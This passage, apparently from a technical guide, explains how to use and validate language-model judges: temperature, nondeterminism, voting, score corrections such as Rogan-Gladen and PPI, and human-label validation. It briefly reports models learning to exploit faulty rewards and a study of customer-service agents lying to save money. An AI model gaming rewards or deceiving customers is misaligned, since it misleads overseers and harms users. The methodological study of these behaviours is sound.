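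Temperature mattered more for the small models. In single calls without reasoning, raising it from 0 to 1 increased kappa from 0.564 to 0.750 for Nano and from 0.668 to 0.756 for Mini, but hardly affected the other two judges.

A stricter voting rule can help when a judge is too lenient. In Grayzel's study, a majority vote over three runs of GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 84.7% of proofs. Requiring all three runs to pass a proof raised agreement to 88.8%, because it removed false passes that came from only two of the three runs.

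### Choosing an effort setting

A model's effort setting is a poor measure of how much it thinks. In Frohn's study, Gemini 3 Flash used no reasoning tokens at low effort, which explains why its kappa barely changed from the minimal setting. It thought more at medium effort than at high, and scored slightly higher at medium. Gemini 3.1 Pro's amount of thinking hardly varied between settings, so its flat scores are weak evidence about the value of reasoning. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 showed visible thinking in none of 720 forced-choice calls at low or medium effort and in 24 of 720 at high. A developer comparing settings should therefore first check how many reasoning tokens the model used at each.

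For short answers with a reference, low reasoning effort is a reasonable starting point. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models graded 600 answers to very difficult exam questions. Switching between low and default effort changed a judge's accuracy by an average of 0.1 percentage points. Most of the ground truth came from the judges themselves, because the researchers accepted any label on which at least 90% of the 60 judge setups agreed. People labeled the 47 disputed answers, and the average difference on those was still only 0.3 points.

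Grading a proof takes more effort even with a reference solution, because a valid proof can take a different route and the judge has to follow each step. The same probably applies to long calculations and code. The effort needed depends on how much checking remains once the judge has the reference, so a difficult question can still have an answer that is easy to grade.

More reasoning is unlikely to fix a disagreement about the grading rules. When Rao and Callison-Burch reran their rubric judges at high effort, the judges still repeated most of the decision models' confident errors. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, a more detailed prompt cut the share of errors that were false passes from 81.3% to 52.4%, while changing the reasoning effort changed that share by only 2.3 percentage points on average. If a judge is too lenient or too strict, it is better to try revising the prompt before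 changing the effort.

A developer can compare the accuracy of two effort settings by labeling only the test items on which their verdicts differ, since the other items can't affect which setting is more accurate. For Gemini's 200 proofs, people would have needed to grade only ten. Running one of the settings twice shows how many verdicts change by chance. If higher effort changes no more verdicts than a repeat run does, there is little reason to pay for it.

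## Temperature and repeated grading

Temperature affects a judge's verdicts by changing the probabilities of the words it could write next. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a score, $z_i$. At temperature $T$, the probability of choosing token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, so likely tokens become more likely. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, so by convention the program then always takes the token with the highest score.

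Suppose a judge replies only "pass" or "fail". At temperature 1, it passes one answer 55% of the time and another 99% of the time. If $p$ is the chance of a pass, two calls return different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$:

| Temperature | Near-even answer: chance of a pass | Two calls differ | Clear answer: chance of a pass | Two calls differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% | 99% | 2% |
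| 0.5 | 60% | 48% | 99.99% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 39% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If one verdict is already much likelier than the other, halving the temperature makes the grader return it almost every time, but this barely improves consistency when the two are about equally likely. Those cases need a temperature close to zero, at which the grader always returns the likelier verdict, which may be wrong.

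A judge that reasons before giving its verdict can vary in more ways, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning. An early difference can lead to a different verdict, even if the judge assigns high probability to whichever verdict it reaches.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

A model hosted on a provider's servers may not calculate exactly the same scores each time. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

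*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes nondeterminism mostly to changes in server load, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Providers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the model. Batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, so a judge's output may depend on other customers' requests. The paper argues that a common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, is not the main cause.

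*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists two other possible causes without testing them. Some models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, and other requests processed in the same batch may affect which ones. Providers may also run the same model on different hardware.

A tiny change in the scores affects which token comes next only when two tokens are almost tied. But a judge that writes a long explanation is likely to reach several near ties, and any of them can change the text that follows.

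### Models that don't let users set the temperature

Users in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, report that GPT-5's API returns an error for any temperature other than 1. Documentation from Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, lists temperature and token probabilities among the settings that reasoning models don't support. Token probabilities could show how close to even a verdict was. The restriction seems to apply to reasoning rather than to the whole GPT-5 family, because a table in another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning effort is set to "none".

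OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reason, and forum users disagree about it. One possible reason is that long reasoning works badly at low temperatures, because a model that always picks the most likely token can get stuck repeating itself. In a pilot test by Ayyagari, about 24% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero had no readable verdict, apparently because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The test gave the model an unusually small thinking budget, so the rate isn't typical.

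A fixed temperature of 1 may make grades less repeatable. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026), four models each graded the same homework from 23 students five times:

| Judge | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest range for one student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 15 | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11 | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 6.5 points |

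Hajizada and colleagues link this pattern to temperature, since GPT-4.1 can run at temperature zero and the GPT-5 models can't. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. The test is also strict, because a change of score on any question usually changes the total.

### How often verdicts flip

Changing the temperature of a single model gives better evidence. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two judges choose the better of two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at zero. The study defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on the question:

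$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of times the most common verdict occurred}}{\text{number of verdicts}}$$

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 1, most questions flipped much less often than average, with median rates of 4% and 6%, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20% for each judge. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so flips are probably rarer when one response is clearly better.

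Some of these flips may not be random. The study varied the order of the two responses, so a judge that always favored the first one would keep changing its choice even if it was perfectly repeatable. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1-mini still had a flip rate of 50% on one question, which such a judge could produce. The test at temperature zero also slightly exaggerates the improvement because it used 10 trials instead of 50. A judge that chose at random would have an average flip rate of 38% over 10 trials and 44% over 50.

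Ayyagari had four judges at temperature zero compare responses from ten models with those of one fixed model, always in the same order, and repeated every comparison ten times. The flip rate is the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs in which the two verdicts differ. This gives higher figures than Yagubyan's definition for the same behavior. If a judge returns one verdict nine times and another once, the flip rate is 10% by Yagubyan's definition and 20% by Ayyagari's, because the verdicts differ in 9 of the 45 pairs.

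The table shows Ayyagari's results on two sets of chat prompts:

| Judge at temperature zero | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, 39.6% of pairs of runs disagreed. This figure was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in the number of comparisons on which their verdicts changed. All four judges ran on Google's cloud service, and the rates could differ elsewhere. The measured rates may also be too low, because the service could have reused some stored replies.

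Both studies asked judges which response was better. A judge with a reference answer should have fewer near-even decisions, but neither study tested this.

### Why averages and rankings move less

Random changes in single verdicts partly cancel out over many items. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a judge that scored how sycophantic a response was, meaning how far it flattered the user or gave in to their views. The judge scored each of 30 responses, ten at each of three intended levels of sycophancy, five times at each of three temperatures, for a total of 450 calls. "Spread" is the standard deviation of a response's five scores at a given temperature, averaged over the 30 responses.

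| Temperature | Spread | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.88 |

The spread grew about fifteenfold, but the ranking hardly changed. The ranking was easy to preserve because the three levels ranged from open rejection to extravagant praise. The researchers also averaged the five scores before ranking the responses, which removed some of the noise.

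Ayyagari's rankings are a harder test because some of the ten models were nearly tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same top three and top five in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed between runs in at least 51% of pairs. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which almost never flipped, had a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

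Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, and checked whether each held in all ten runs of every judge that had evaluated it. Eight held, and random variation caused only two of the seven failures. In three others, the judges disagreed about the winner, and in the remaining two, every judge consistently preferred the model expected to lose. The expectations came from sources such as vendors' product tiers and public leaderboards, so a failure doesn't show that a judge was wrong.

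Repeated grading can't make up for having too few questions. For six of the nine pairs of neighboring models in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, the lead was too small for 95% confidence that the higher-ranked model was better. The number was still six when Ayyagari removed the judge's random variation from the calculation, so more runs would not help.

### The essay-scoring audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared random variation with other differences between judges. Twelve models each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam three times, at a temperature of 0.7 and on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The study then divided the variance of the scores among its sources:

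| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays and between their topics | 60.2% |
| Some judges being stricter than others overall | 16.7% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular essays or topics | 15.3% |
| The same judge scoring the same essay again | 7.8% |

The last row corresponds to a standard deviation of about 43 points. That could matter to a student near a pass mark, but it has little effect on an average over all the essays:

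$$\frac{43}{\sqrt{977}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

Sunkavalli also scored a sample of essays at temperature zero with 11 of the judges. Their average scores differed from those at temperature 0.7 by at most 9 points. The choice of judge mattered far more. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points higher than humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

Averaging repeated scores doesn't correct this strictness. With three scores per essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6's root-mean-square error was 243 points. If its random variation was average for the group, the error would be about 246 points with one score per essay and 242 with an unlimited number. In a separate test, the best judge's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained raters for only one of four sets of English essays.

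### What a majority vote can fix

With pass-or-fail verdicts, a developer can take a majority vote instead of an average. If each call is independently right with probability $p$, the chance that at least three of five calls are right is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For $p = 0.7$, this is 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. For $p = 0.3$, it is about 16%, so voting reinforces a consistent mistake. The table shows how the effect grows with the number of votes:

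| Chance that one call is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |

A benchmark usually contains items of several kinds. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of being right on each of 80 answers and a 30% chance on each of another 20. One call per answer gets 78 right on average, and a majority vote over five calls gets 82.6. The average falls to 81.5 with 11 votes and approaches 80 as more are added. The first few votes correct most of the mistakes on the 80 easier answers. After that, extra votes mainly remove lucky successes on the other 20, which is probably why nine votes lowered one judge's score on RuVerBench.

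Yagubyan estimated how many times a judge must be called to get a stable verdict. At temperature 1, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about 3 calls, and 95% took 11. Yagubyan describes verdicts that differ from the majority as incorrect, but the majority shows only which response the judge usually chooses, since nobody had established which response was better.

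Lowering the temperature can often replace voting. If a judge gives its verdict immediately, one call at temperature zero normally returns the verdict that would win a large vote at temperature 1. If the judge reasons first, the results can differ, because temperature zero follows one line of reasoning while voting samples several. A developer should compare the two methods against human labels, since Frohn's two smaller GPT-5.4 judges agreed more closely with people at temperature 1 than at zero.

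### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Repeating the same prompt can't reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare pairs of responses in both orders. When the two responses were similar in quality, the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts across the two orders about 38% of the time. This rate stayed within 0.1 percentage points as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. In a separate test with 20 calls per prompt, they estimated that a verdict matched the judge's usual one at least 97% of the time.

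*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared repeated model scores with human ratings. Two small open-weight judge models used a rubric to score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people also scored every answer.

| Judge | Answers with three identical scores | Correlation with the human average | Average score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points higher |
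| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points higher |

Disagreement among the human graders can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.967. Both judges are small and old by current standards, so stronger ones would probably agree with people more. But the more repeatable judge was also further from the human scores. On mathematics questions, Llama-3-8B's correlation with people was 0.03.

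## Validating a judge and correcting the scores it produces

A judge's consistent mistakes shift a benchmark's score, and only human labels can show by how much. The shift depends on the judge's recall, $r$, and its false-pass rate, $f$, which is the share of failed runs that it passes. The formula from the comparison of judge models gives the average judged score, $p$, of an agent that truly succeeds on a share $s$ of its runs:

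$$p = rs + f(1-s)$$

Suppose a judge's recall is 0.90 and its false-pass rate is 0.15. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time scores 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.60, or 45%. One that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 60%. The gap between the agents shrinks from 20 points to 15 in the judge's scores.

The second score is right because six false passes per 100 runs cancel six false fails. This judge's scores are too high when an agent's true success rate is below 60% and too low when it is above 60%. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its runs would score only 82.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warn that some reported improvements may come from such errors rather than from better models.

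### Recovering the true score

Solving the equation for $s$ gives a correction:

$$s = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

For the first agent, this is (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), which recovers the true 40%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator, $r-f$, is called Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad work equally often. Dividing by $J$ magnifies any error in the judged score. A 3-point error becomes 4 points if $J$ is 0.75, but 15 points if $J$ is 0.2.

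Developers also have to estimate $r$ and $f$ from a limited number of human labels. If the judge grades $n$ runs, and people separately label $m_1$ successful runs and $m_0$ failed ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{r-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-s)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{s^2 r(1-r)}{m_1}}$$

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 of the first agent's runs and people label another 100, of which 40 are successes. The corrected score is then 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 9.7 points. The uncorrected score is 45% with a margin of 3.1 points, but this narrower interval excludes the true value. Having the judge grade more runs would barely narrow the corrected score's margin, which would still be 8.8 points with an unlimited number of judged runs.

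Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The interval is short because the judge's raw pass rate and false-pass rate are both 30%, which makes the corrected score zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. If the same judge's raw pass rate were 50%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels.

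### When error rates differ between agents

The correction works only if the error rates in the labeled sample also apply to the runs being scored. Suppose a second agent also succeeds 40% of the time but describes its failures more convincingly, so the judge passes 30% of them. Its judged score is 54%. Correcting this with the first agent's error rates gives 52%, which widens the false gap between the two agents from 9 points to 12.

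*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more severe case, in which two small models answered biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
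| Corrected with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using shared error rates made the wrong answer much worse, and its interval still excluded the true value. With separate rates, the result was no longer falsely certain, but $J$ was so low for Gemma that the interval was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

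A judge's error rates can also change with task difficulty or the agent's strength. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that grade answers during training. In one of them, a verifier without reference answers passed 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers but 83% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% of those to the easiest. A correction based on an older agent or easier tasks could therefore be badly wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can estimate error rates separately for different groups of outputs, which helps if developers can identify the groups where the judge's error rates differ.

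A judge without reference answers can reverse a ranking. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with yes-or-no questions, where the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. If every tested model gets all the questions right that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake. The best model therefore gets the lowest score.

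### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false-pass rate. People label a random sample of the runs, and the difference between their pass rate and the judge's on that sample is used to adjust the judge's score on the rest:

$$\hat{s} = p + (h - p_L)$$

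$p$ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabeled runs, and $h$ and $p_L$ are the human and judge pass rates on the labeled ones. Suppose the judge passes 45% of 1,000 unlabeled runs. On 100 labeled runs, it passes 47 and people pass 42. The corrected pass rate is 45% + (42% − 47%), or 40%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the verdicts get:

$$\hat{s} = h + \lambda(p - p_L)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. A program sets $\lambda$ to minimize the estimated variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

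The next table compares the methods for an agent with a true success rate of 40% and the same judge as before. The margins follow from variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| Method | 95% margin with 100 random human labels and 1,000 other verdicts |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±9.7 points |
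| PPI | ±7.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.8 points |

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is no more precise than using the 100 human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the labeled items are a random subset. Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone would have been more precise than their Rogan-Gladen estimate for all seven judges they tested on one set of chat preferences. On another set, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction did better than human labels alone.

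PPI++ makes the 100 labels in the example as informative as about 198. In general, it multiplies the value of the labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels, $m$ is the number of labeled runs and $N$ is the total. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, when each label does the work of about one and a half, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software, evalstats, refuses to apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

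Dorner and colleagues prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can more than halve the number of human labels needed. A judge with a reference answer may save more, because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

PPI depends on the labeled runs being representative. Suppose people label runs on easier tasks, where the agent succeeds 60% of the time. The judge's false passes and false fails cancel out on those tasks, so PPI estimates zero bias and leaves the 45% score on the harder tasks uncorrected. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 40% if $r$ and $f$ are the same on both sets. If the judge also makes more mistakes on hard tasks, both methods fail.

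Even when the questions for humans to label are chosen at random, the estimate can be poor if the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell just outside its interval of 5.9 to 23.7. With a judge this weak, the method relies mostly on the human-labeled questions, which may have favored Gemma by chance.

A judge's scores still need correcting when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated studies of two equally good systems and ran ordinary significance tests on the uncorrected scores. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. One likely reason is that a precise judge's scores have little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. For pass-or-fail verdicts,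 a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The corrected tests kept the error rate close to the intended 5% when the labels came from a random sample.

### The same error rates in training

Youden's $J$ also determines how much a model can learn from an imperfect judge. In group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to a question, and training favors those with above-average rewards. A right answer earns a reward with probability $r$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. If the judge's errors are random, subtracting the average reward removes the part that right and wrong answers have in common, and the learning signal is proportional to $r-f$, which is $J$.

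Gupta and Joshi find that models can often learn despite many random errors in their rewards. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the training questions, and reached 75.9% with correct rewards. The formula is only a rough guide, though, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with 30% of the rewards reversed.

False passes are far more harmful when a model can learn to produce them, because training can make a rare mistake common. In one experiment, the reward program wrongly passed answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the program worked correctly. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became just "Thought Process:" because the judge tended to pass answers that began this way.

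### Designing a validation

Human graders should label the work without seeing the judge's verdicts or explanations, which could influence them. They should also have the same information as the judge. The experts who labeled AgentRewardBench had more, because they could open the websites. A second set of labels, made with full access, can show how much the evidence missing from the judge's input matters.

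The sample needs enough successes and failures to estimate both error rates. With 60 failed runs, a false-pass rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and with 20 the margin is about 16. The sample should also include difficult cases, runs from every agent being compared and some worthless answers. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Llama-3-70B passed answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o passed them 15% of the time. If developers oversample difficult cases, the sample no longer represents ordinary runs, so they must weight the results before using them to correct a score.

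A developer who revises a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with a set of labels can't use those labels to measure its accuracy, so the final test needs held-out items. The developer should also decide before seeing the results how accurate the judge has to be, since afterward it is tempting to choose a standard that the preferred judge meets.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) follows much of this advice. The study tests whether customer-service agents lie to customers when lying would save the company money. Two people independently labeled 60 conversations without seeing any verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. The researchers used 30 of the conversations for development, and the other 30 were labeled only after the judge's prompt was final. To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and a "false-positive rate"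 of at most 15% on both sets.

| Judge | Kappa, development | Kappa, held-out | False positives | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

The study defines false positives as the share of the judge's "lie" labels that people rejected, which is 1 minus precision. The rate $f$ in the Rogan-Gladen formula is instead the share of honest conversations that the judge labeled as lies.

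Sixty conversations are too few to separate these judges reliably. If a judge agreed with people on 56 of 60, its true agreement could be anywhere from about 84% to 97%. Gemini failed because of the development set but matched every label on the held-out set. Its kappa over both sets (0.811) was almost the same as GPT-5.1's (0.815).

Two qualified judges could also give different scores. When the researchers regraded conversations from three agents, Claude Haiku's estimates of how often agents lied differed from GPT-5.1's by an average of 6.8 percentage points and by as much as 16. This was partly because the program counted Claude's replies as "no lie" when it couldn't read them. Validation should therefore cover the whole grading process, including what happens when a reply has the wrong format.

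### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

Instead of setting a minimum kappa, researchers can test whether a judge would be an adequate substitute for one of the human graders. Calderon and colleagues proposed such a method, the alternative annotator test, in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Set aside one grader, and compare that person's scores and the judge's with the scores of the remaining graders.
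2. Count how often the judge is at least as close to the remaining graders as the person is, and how often the person is at least as close as the judge.
3. Count a win for the judge if a statistical test shows that it does better than the person, or falls short by less than a small allowance for its lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every grader. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

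*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to judges that grade written solutions to German law exam cases. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions, with three reviewers per solution, without knowing who had written them. People wrote 30 of the solutions, 15 of them with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15.

The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed fairly well with people. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa on whether a solution should pass was 0.60. Its average score was almost identical to theirs on a 100-point scale. On the solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 won against three of the five reviewers and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won against two and failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Qwen3.5 model won against at most one and also failed.

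GPT-5.4-mini won against none of the reviewers on the solutions written by language models, although its scores correlated with theirs at 0.64. All six judges did worse on these solutions than on those written by people. This matters because judges usually grade the work of language models.

A judge can fail the test without being worse than a person, because a win requires statistical evidence and each reviewer graded an average of only nine of the model-written solutions. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items per grader. The passes are also uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of wins on the human-written solutions ran from 15% to 95%.

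A judge that can't replace a reviewer may still be useful for comparing models. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 systems with each of the other five judges, and these rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. This shows that the judges agreed with one another, but not that their rankings were correct.

### Why disputed items can make a judge look better than people

Researchers sometimes find that, on items where people disagree, the judge matches the typical human rating better than individual people do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the "judge" is another person.

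One reanalysis used ratings of 1,163 short summaries of code, each rated by three people. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. On the summaries where all three people gave different content ratings, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human graders by 0.43 for both Java and Python.

He and colleagues then put one of the three people in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person appeared to beat the others by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to lead by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

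Selecting items because two people disagreed on them guarantees that those two people's measured agreement will be low. The third human grader and the model judge had no part in the selection, so their agreement doesn't fall in the same way.

Comparing a judge with several people's combined rating can also make the judge look better than it is, as in ClawTrack's test. On disputed ratings of how well a message explained a code change, GPT-4's agreement with the median of six people was 0.63, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

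To avoid the selection effect, one group of people can identify the disputed items and a separate group can provide the ratings for the comparison. When He and colleagues divided the six raters this way, GPT-4's lead on the disputed messages fell almost to zero (0.03). The raters were judging quality, but the same problem could arise when people disagree about whether an agent completed a task.
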